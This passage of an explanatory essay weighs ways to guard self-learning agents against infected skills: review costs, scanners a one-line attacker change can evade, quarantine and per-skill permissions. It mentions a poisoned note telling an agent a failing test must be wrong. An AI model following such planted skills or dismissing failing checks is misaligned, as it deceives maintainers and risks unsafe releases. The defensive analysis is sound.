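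The main practical problem is again the number of approvals, because memory can change in every session. The maintainer could instead freeze the release agent's state and let a separate copy learn, then update the release agent once a month after a proper review. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a similar but smaller freeze that fixes a skill's trust level at the start of a session.

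### The cost of reviewing 30 skills a week

Suppose an agent writes 30 skills a week, or 1,500 in a 50-week year, and 1% of them are infected. A reviewer needs ten minutes per skill and catches 90% of the infected skills she reads. The company can have her read every skill, or it can use automatic quarantine, which holds the skills a detector flags and adds the rest to the library immediately. The table uses the detection and false-positive rates that Wu and colleagues measured on newly written skills. The other numbers are illustrative.

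| Method | Skills she reads in a year | Hours | Infected skills that get through, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every skill | 1,500 | 250 | 1.5 |
| Code scanner (19% false positives) | 295 | 49 | 3.5 |
| Code scanner, after the one-line change | 283 | 47 | 14 |
| Injection classifier (43% false positives) | 640 | 107 | 13.5 |

Reading everything takes five hours a week. As long as the attacker does not adapt, the scanner saves four of those hours and lets through only two more infected skills a year. Once the attacker adapts, the reviewer spends almost as much time on false alarms, and nearly every infected skill gets through.

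Full review also depends on the reviewer's attention. She would read about 99 harmless skills for each infected one, and if boredom made her catch fewer than 77% of the infected ones, full review would let more of them through than the scanner combined with an attentive reviewer. The counter-prompt takes almost no staff time, so it makes sense to add it with either approach.

### Whether the limits defeat the purpose

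Companies adopt learning agents so that the agents can improve without someone approving every step. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, concludes that manual checks cannot keep pace as companies deploy more agents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their quarantine limits self-evolution. If a skill waits a week for review, the agent may have to solve the same problem several times in the meantime.

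*SoK* reports that skills written by agents sometimes worsen later performance, while skills chosen by people are more dependable. A gate that rejects bad skills could therefore improve the agent's performance as well as protect it.

A common reply is to review only changes that touch credentials or releases. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* sets out a similar rule, under which an unverified skill needs human approval for every irreversible action, such as publishing a package, while a verified skill needs approval only for actions outside its declared list. *SkillGuard* (2026) also proposes permissions for each skill, including for accessing secrets, running code and using the network. If only three of the 30 weekly skills needed such access, review time would fall from five hours to 30 minutes.

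This works only if a program outside the model enforces the limits, because a malicious skill can leave an action off its list. It also misses changes that affect a release indirectly, such as the earlier note that a failing test must be wrong, which uses no credentials. *SkillGuard* points out that a skill's instructions can influence the agent's reasoning before it calls any tool.

The reply is therefore convincing only if "touching a release" includes everything the release agent reads. For that agent, nearly every change would need review. An agent that only drafts fixes could learn much more freely if it has no publishing credential and runs where it cannot reach one. The maintainer would still have to review the code it writes, as she would a stranger's contribution.
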